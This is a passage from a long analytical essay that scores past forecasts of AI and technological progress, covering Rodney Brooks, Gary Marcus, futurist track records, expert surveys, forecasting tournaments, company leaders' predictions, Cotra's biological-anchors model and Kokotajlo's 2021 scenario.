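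The format helps Brooks, though, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too soon, and counts as correct even if it never happens. He is open about this. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them as "not wrong" in the 2030s. He has done less well where he named a latest date. Weekly suborbital tourist flights will not happen by 2026, the talking assistant was late by his own judgement, and he says his expectation that a city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger.

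The suborbital prediction missed because a condition it depended on failed. It still had a small chance of coming true at the end of 2025, because Blue Origin was planning more launch sites and vehicles. Then NASA welcomed competition to land its astronauts on the Moon, and Blue Origin paused tourist flights for two years to concentrate on the lunar work. He could not have foreseen this from the trend in tourist flights.

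The most disputable verdict is on driverless taxis. Brooks discounts Waymo's service because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. This is a reasonable objection, since many of the cars waited at dark traffic lights for human confirmation and blocked junctions when the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025. But he wrongly assumed that companies would not offer such a service until the cars could manage alone. A city planner who relied on his 2032 date would have expected the service eight years too late. Brooks does count services with remote help when he scores his 50-city prediction, which is correct even under that looser definition.

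He is similarly generous to himself about the "next big thing". He wrote in 2018 that it would come from published work, and the main paper behind large language models had appeared in 2017. He also admits that he had no idea it would be language models. But by his own description these models are deep learning on a larger scale, which is hardly something beyond deep learning, and a strict judge would say that deep learning itself remained the big thing. He may be too hard on himself about the talking assistant. Widely used chatbots began storing information from earlier conversations in 2024, so another judge could say that this prediction came true on time.

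A scorecard also leaves out whatever the forecaster never thought to predict. Brooks says he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. He almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing it, so his record partly reflects his decision to keep to subjects he knew.

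### Marcus's claims

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who objected to METR's headline chart, is harder to score because much of his criticism gives no date or measure to test it against. In March 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If the title is a forecast that progress would stall, it failed. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the time horizon of the best model grew about 180-fold in the three years after that. Marcus had also recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he points out that many current systems use tools such as code interpreters, so he deserves some credit on the direction of research.

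Marcus has also made testable predictions. In May 2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on them, which Musk did not accept. Marcus said AI would not be able to follow a film and say accurately what was going on, reliably answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions, or turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

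Three years before the deadline, Marcus's predictions about code and proofs look weakest. AI systems already write programs much longer than 10,000 lines and translate difficult proofs into checkable form, though people may still dispute whether they do so "reliably" and for "arbitrary" proofs. His prediction about the kitchen looks much safer, for the same reasons that Brooks's predictions about home robots have held up. His list therefore depended on the assumption that several quite different abilities would all remain difficult, but progress has been much faster on text and code than on physical work.

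In December 2024 Gary Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet is a much better test than the essay because it has a numerical threshold, a deadline and an opponent.

### The dispute over futurists in general

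The wider dispute is between Karnofsky and Luu. Karnofsky had Arb score the predictions in the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and took about eight weeks to find and grade the predictions. It offered $5 for each correction that led to a change.

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky focuses on predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, Clarke did about as well, and Heinlein was closer to 35%. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's correct predictions were often far from obvious, while Heinlein's included safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it. Karnofsky judges the three mediocre as a group but not hopeless.

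Luu's review is much harsher. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored the accuracy of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions at 3%, Kurzweil's at 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

They disagree partly because they scored different people. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score higher than the futurists on the Wikipedia list even under stricter scoring rules.

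The same predictions can also score differently depending on the grading rules. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and ambiguous or nearly right. Karnofsky leaves out the middle group, whereas Luu counts near misses as misses. Luu also rejects some predictions that Arb marked as right, such as one saying that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, because nothing could have proved it false. Suppose judges find 40 predictions right, 40 wrong and 20 nearly right. Leaving out the near misses gives a score of 50%, and counting them as misses gives 40%. If the judges then discard 15 of the correct predictions as too vague, the score falls to 25 out of 85, or 29%.

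Luu is less convincing on Kurzweil's 2019 score. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", based partly on Armstrong's studies. Luu objects that Armstrong added up all the ratings, which does not show what share of the predictions came true. If the ratings for each prediction are averaged, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true", so Luu prefers a score of 3% to Armstrong's 12%, the share of all ratings that were "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle whenever assessors disagree. By the same method, only 32 predictions, or 30%, round to "false", compared with 52% of the ratings. Luu also says that assessors skipped questions arbitrarily. This is a fair criticism of the 2009 study, in which most volunteers rated only some of the claims, but 24 of the 34 assessors in the 2019 study rated every one.

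Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether a thoughtful person can say anything useful about the world decades ahead, and getting half of some difficult predictions right is encouraging for that purpose. Luu asks which methods produce predictions that come true as written, a standard closer to what someone needs before acting on a predicted date.

Luu did find some better forecasters, but acknowledges choosing them from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, and most of them covered the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his settled bets, usually by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Luu notes that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely, and the same applies to many of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates.

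Luu attributes the success of Yegge and of Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s to deep knowledge of their subject. The Dartmouth group also knew their subject deeply, but they predicted AI less accurately than Dreyfus, who lacked that knowledge. This may be because Yegge and the Microsoft executives were mostly judging how far existing technologies would spread over a few years, and could watch it happening. The Dartmouth group, in 1955, was trying to predict when something would arrive that nobody had yet built.

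## How surveys, tournaments and company leaders fared

Judges of Kurzweil's or Asimov's predictions had to pick them out of books many years later. Survey and tournament organisers write their questions in advance and put them to many people at once, usually asking for probabilities. Enough of these questions can now be scored to show what forecasters tend to get wrong and in which direction.

### What researchers expected in 2016

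In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach human level and when it would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code, and 352 answered. For each task, researchers gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a well-funded lab could achieve it within a year of trying.

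In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked these tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow a year for attempting the tasks, Levermore used the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years. These implied that AI would have managed about nine of the tasks, and Levermore counted ten.

Levermore published two versions of the analysis, one with a Brier score of 0.21 and the other with 0.19. Both count ten tasks as achieved, and neither explains the difference. Levermore's method rounds each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. Applying it to the published table of median answers and verdicts gives 6.8 ÷ 32, or 0.21, which matches the higher score. The score would be 0.19, with the count still at ten, if one achieved task with a forecast rounded to 10% had failed and one failed task with a forecast rounded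 to 50% had succeeded.

Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference, since interpolating between their dates gives a score of 0.22 instead of 0.21. Someone who knew only that AI would do ten of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Shuffling the researchers' dates among the tasks worsened their score to 0.31, so they did have some idea of which tasks would come first.

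Most of the dates the researchers predicted have now arrived. They gave 28 of the tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by 2026, and nine of those a 90% chance, so about 18 should have been achieved if the forecasts were well calibrated. Besides Levermore's ten tasks, chatbots can now write a high-school history essay that earns good marks and translate as well as an untrained bilingual person. A lenient judge would add several more, such as reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor. The researchers were therefore about right or somewhat too optimistic on these nearer tasks, with any excess optimism mostly about games and robots. For example, they gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human Angry Birds players by 2022, but it still had not done so by February 2023.

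The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics, where their dates were too late. They gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a very difficult exam for undergraduates, by 2051. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, well above the best human score. They also gave AI an even chance of thinking up and proving theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and his co-authors had used as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. The proof may not strictly meet the terms of the forecast, because a person thought up the theorem in 1859, but it came 40 years before the researchers' median date for a task of this kind.

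### A date that keeps moving closer

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, so nobody can score the answers yet. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median dates as 2061 in the first survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042. The median moved two years earlier over the six years before ChatGPT came out, and 17 years earlier over the next two.

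Some of that change may come from who answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 replies, up from 738 the year before. The 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, had 1,580 usable replies from almost 20,000 invitations. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to reply, and they expected human-level AI sooner. Correcting for either group would probably make the median date earlier.

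The wording of a survey question affects the answers more than the sample of respondents does. In 2024, researchers who were asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. On a narrower question in 2016, some researchers thought AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years, but when AI Impacts asked others for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Anyone who scores the survey therefore has to say which version of the question they are scoring.

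By 2024 many researchers had shortened their general AI timelines. But their median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was still about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Less than two years later, in September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when Schmidt made it in July 2025.

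### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. The 111 questions ran for periods ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) compared these with Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed.

Overall, the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could easily be due to chance.

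The errors on computing power are less informative than they look, because some of the questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases have no AI chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The benchmark errors are more relevant, and they show that forecasters were already underestimating AI's abilities before ChatGPT.

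Overall accuracy was poor. Metaculus used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all possible answers gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. An earlier, smaller series of AI questions, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, had averaged 1.77, so the subject of AI does not fully explain the low score. Forecasts on questions with longer horizons did no worse, but the horizons ranged only from a few months to about two years.

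### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

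| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is read as the chance of a result at least this good, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50%. Both groups averaged less than that, so they were too pessimistic about AI progress, and the superforecasters were far too pessimistic. But the same improvements in language models led to all four results, so the results are not independent evidence of bias.

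The same forecasters were too hopeful about machines that somebody has to build and install. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. These errors are hard to reconcile with the view that forecasters simply lack imagination.

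Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did worse than two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still didn't beat extending the trend. Expecting little change helps superforecasters on most questions about world events, but it may have hurt their forecasts about AI.

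Experts and superforecasters can be compared again in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next group expected much faster progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 took part. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results for five benchmarks:

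| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters overestimated only SWE-bench Verified. They were almost exactly right about two of the benchmarks and too low on the other two. They did much better than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but their task was also much easier because they were looking one year ahead instead of two or three. Those who answered late could also draw on the results of OpenAI's newly announced o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

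Some people explained their forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking, with an assumption about companies rather than AI. They expected developers to keep quiet about high scores to avoid scrutiny, but this turned out to be false.

The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and the right one was probably about $6.4 billion. Correcting it would not have been enough, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion, and tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

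Forecasters also gave median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than for answering 50% each time.

Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They predicted 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate over the whole survey than those who expected it later.

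### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys record opinions once, but the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people for three years. LEAP questions them every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and staff of policy institutes.

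The panel's experts disagree widely. In one round, they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. AI solved or substantially helped to solve one of the problems about a year after they answered.

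The panel's benchmark forecasts went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. But the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the leap in ability was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

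Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published his own forecasting errors. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. One of his explanations is that he thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

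This suggests extending the trend in the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of the percentage. The odds grew about 34-fold between the 2% before o3 and the 40.7% a year later, and nine more months at that rate gives 90%, close to what happened. But starting from o3's 24% gives only 55%, so the better formula would have helped only a forecaster who also chose the right starting point.

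In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. A figure of four hours has also been reported for that model.

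The experts thought an eight-hour horizon would probably take until 2030. Reaching it from just over three hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or five or six months on the fast trend and under ten months on the slow one. The trend would have to slow very sharply, and soon, for the experts' date to be right. The superforecasters, who said 2028, were also assuming a slowdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical parts of their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which experts gave AGI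 an even chance moves to about 2057, as implied by their other answers. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which gives an unconditional probability of 50% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

The panel had clearly raised its estimate of AI's importance since its first round, nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, and they now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected it later. Both groups still expect AGI far later than the AI Futures Project does.

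Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average LEAP expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. This figure is a forecast of other people's future opinions, not the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first described the question in a way that hid this distinction, but corrected its report after titotal and another reader objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

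### What company leaders said

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were too optimistic, but only a little. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18. Some well-known statements allow a check:

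| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | It was not, and in January 2026 he said the end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Little sign of it in most companies that year |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's own code by May 2026 |
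| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out new insights | They did so in mathematics |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the first three as missed. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. But the site picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, so 20% is probably not the leaders' usual success rate.

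Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule if it applies only to Anthropic, where AI was writing close to 90% of the code after 14 months, but his words suggest he meant all software, and in that case it doesn't fit. The accuracy of Altman's forecast about agents also depends on which companies it covers. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that agents did change one company's output, though somewhat late. Both men run companies whose staff use the newest models before anyone else and know how to get the most from them. They seem to have been fairly accurate about what happens at such companies and much too hopeful about how soon others would catch up.

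In an interview reported by Antena 3's *Sam Altman recunoaște că a estimat greșit ritmul*, Sam Altman recalled expecting AI to change many more software businesses soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Customers instead kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools, and he concluded that everyone's timelines had been too ambitious.

Todd's verdict is too kind to Musk, who had already said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. Musk's 2024 forecast set a deadline 21 months away. If it could take up to three times as long, as Todd allows, the deadline would move to mid-2029, making the forecast almost useless for planning. Todd was judging a shorter and more recent period, in which the leaders did better.

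Several of the leaders' larger forecasts are still unresolved. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Altman agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that two or three people with AI will run a billion-dollar company, but expected it sooner than Cowen's estimate of two and a half years. LEAP asked its experts about a much more demanding outcome, three companies each worth $10 billion with no more than five employees, and they gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

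### Abilities, revenue and everyday use

Since 2022, AI has mostly gained abilities sooner than forecast, and forecasting is a recent example. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its users' combined forecast by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck affects any single contest, so this result does not prove that AI has overtaken the professionals, but the mid-2027 projection now looks too late.

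Almost all revenue forecasts have also been too low, even those from people who expected rapid progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading developers may turn out too high.

The record on everyday use is mixed. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than those on benchmarks. The experts expect 18% of American work hours to be AI-assisted in 2030, while Portfolio puts the public's median at 10%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect yet on economic growth or employment. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who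 predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

AI companies can earn high revenue from a few million programmers and office workers while most people's jobs stay much as they were. A forecaster who had seen only the benchmark scores would have expected more change at work, and someone judging only by the slow change at work would have expected lower scores and much less revenue.

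Most of the underestimates since 2022 probably stem from two developments, the rapid improvement of large language models around 2022 and 2023 and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, so they represent fewer independent errors than their number suggests. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. That was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it meant that these forecasts were all too low when the faster trend continued, and would all have been too high if progress had returned to its old pace.

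## How scenarios and quantitative models fared

Survey answers seldom come with reasons, so a scorer can show that the predicted dates were too late without learning why. People can check each input to a quantitative model against what happened. A scenario describes the future as a detailed story, with enough claims along the way that people can check it long before its ending is due.

### How errors grow with time

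Extrapolation has been tested best on the costs of ordinary technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used past cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. Moving through the data year by year, they fitted a trend to the latest five years of changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the data up to that year. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

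Their model is a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by a steady average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. The variance of the error (its average squared size) for a forecast τ years ahead, fitted to m years of data, is then roughly proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, which adds to the forecast's error every year. With ten years of data, the formula gives 5 + 25/10 = 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 + 400/10 = 60 for one twenty years ahead. The variance is therefore eight times as large at twenty years as at five, and the typical error is 2.8 times as large. Misjudging the rate accounts for a third of the variance at five years and two thirds at twenty.

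Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, and the typical yearly shock to their logarithm was 0.24. With shocks of that size, a cost forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.9 after five years and 6.4 after twenty. The forecast date for reaching a given cost is then off by about 1.3 years and 3.7 years, respectively. Transistors were unusually steady for such a fast-improving technology. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks, and on their fitted line, a technology improving as fast as transistors would have date errors of about two years and six years over the same periods.

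These forecasts assume that the technology will keep improving at the same average rate, with the same amount of noise. Some trends in the data broke, but Farmer and Lafond kept those breaks in the test and concluded that they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The actual errors were somewhat larger than the simple formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction.

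The test also has a selection problem. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, including the years the forecasts were supposed to predict, so a technology that stalled early could have been excluded. They report that their basic results don't depend much on which technologies they include, but someone forecasting AI in 2026 cannot know whether AI would have been included.

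If AI's time horizon behaved like these costs, using only recent data would make forecasts less certain. For a forecast five years ahead, the formula gives a relative variance of 8.6 with seven years of data and 17.5 with two. Fitting METR's trend only to models released since 2024 would therefore roughly double the variance, though this may be worth it if the older data describe a trend that has ended.

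A second forecasting method does not necessarily add much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's-law forecasts, which extend a trend over time, with forecasts based on the total amount of a product made so far. The two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that used the computing power of the brain to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP interview with her, defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

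Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then how soon someone could afford it. Nobody knew the first number, so she took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. One guess was all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. The most important guesses assumed a neural network about as powerful as a human brain:

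training computation ≈ F × H × D

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of work, D is the number of examples it has to learn from, and H is how many seconds of work each example takes. (H is not METR's time horizon.) Cotra tried values of H from seconds to years. For the second part, she projected growth in spending, in the computation a dollar buys and in the efficiency of algorithms. Her median forecast was about 2050.

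That date is 24 years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but most forecasters now consider it far too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks for the mistake. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, also helped write "AI 2027" and so has a stake in short timelines, but the numbers come from John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data.

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was to assume that the efficiency of algorithms would rise by about 30% a year, when it has risen by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

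Suppose AI needed a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and under 12 at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the 22 years to 13. Cotra's median was later than 22 years because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. When Crox made the full correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up research, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

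Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was visibly weak at the time. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on image recognition halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She then lengthened the halving time to two and a half years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. That argument was reasonable, but the adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

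Two smaller errors partly offset each other. Cotra did not account for companies letting training runs last longer, which made her date too late. She also assumed that the number of training examples grows more slowly than network size, as its 0.8th power, while a 2022 study found that the two should grow in proportion. For a network a thousand times larger, that means four times as much data as she assumed, or about one more year at the growth rate she expected. Readers of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* disputed whether this should delay the date, since developers could still train in the old way if it worked better.

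Cotra herself stated an important condition, that the model excluded outside events that might halt progress. One reader argued that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every timeline with this condition would look bad in hindsight.

Astral Codex Ten presents it as reassuring that so little had to change to make the model work. This is a little generous, because the bad input is easy to pick out once the answer is known, and someone in 2020 whose model gave 2030 might well have found reasons to adjust something else. The model's range was also too narrow, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected in 2022 that it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range of values would have spread the probability over more years, including earlier ones.

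Well before these post-mortems, Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 within two years (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her forecast changed partly because progress had been faster than she expected and partly because she had lowered the bar. She now thought that AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could soon develop the remaining capabilities.

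In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, meaning that a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. Other forecasters told her this seemed high. By March she thought 10% was about right, and wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule it out. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reviewed ten of her January forecasts five months early. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer she decided that this prediction had failed, but on a closer look the case was less clear than she had thought.

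### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo took a different approach in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like* describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as a story, with few probabilities. Its main claims can now be compared with events:

| Claim | Year given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace GPT-3 with models that also handle images and that they tune as chatbots | 2022 | Nearly right: ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 |
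| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2023 | About right: GPT-4 cost more than $100 million |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | Right until early 2025 |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right: broad US controls began in October 2022 |
| Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | 2024 | Wrong: ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in a year |
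| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Too late: Meta's Cicero played at about that level in 2022 |
| AI assistants do serious paid work, but world growth does not speed up | 2026 | Right, though programmers had useful agents in 2025 |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political territories | 2026 | Mostly wrong |

This is a very good record for a five-year AI forecast, and much better than the dated predictions of most futurists. The hits are specific, and several were far from obvious in 2021. But a different judge could pick other sentences and get a different result, and nobody can calculate a Brier score because the forecast gave no probabilities. The hits also overlap, since most follow from one correct belief, that companies would keep paying for larger language models and that these would keep getting more useful.

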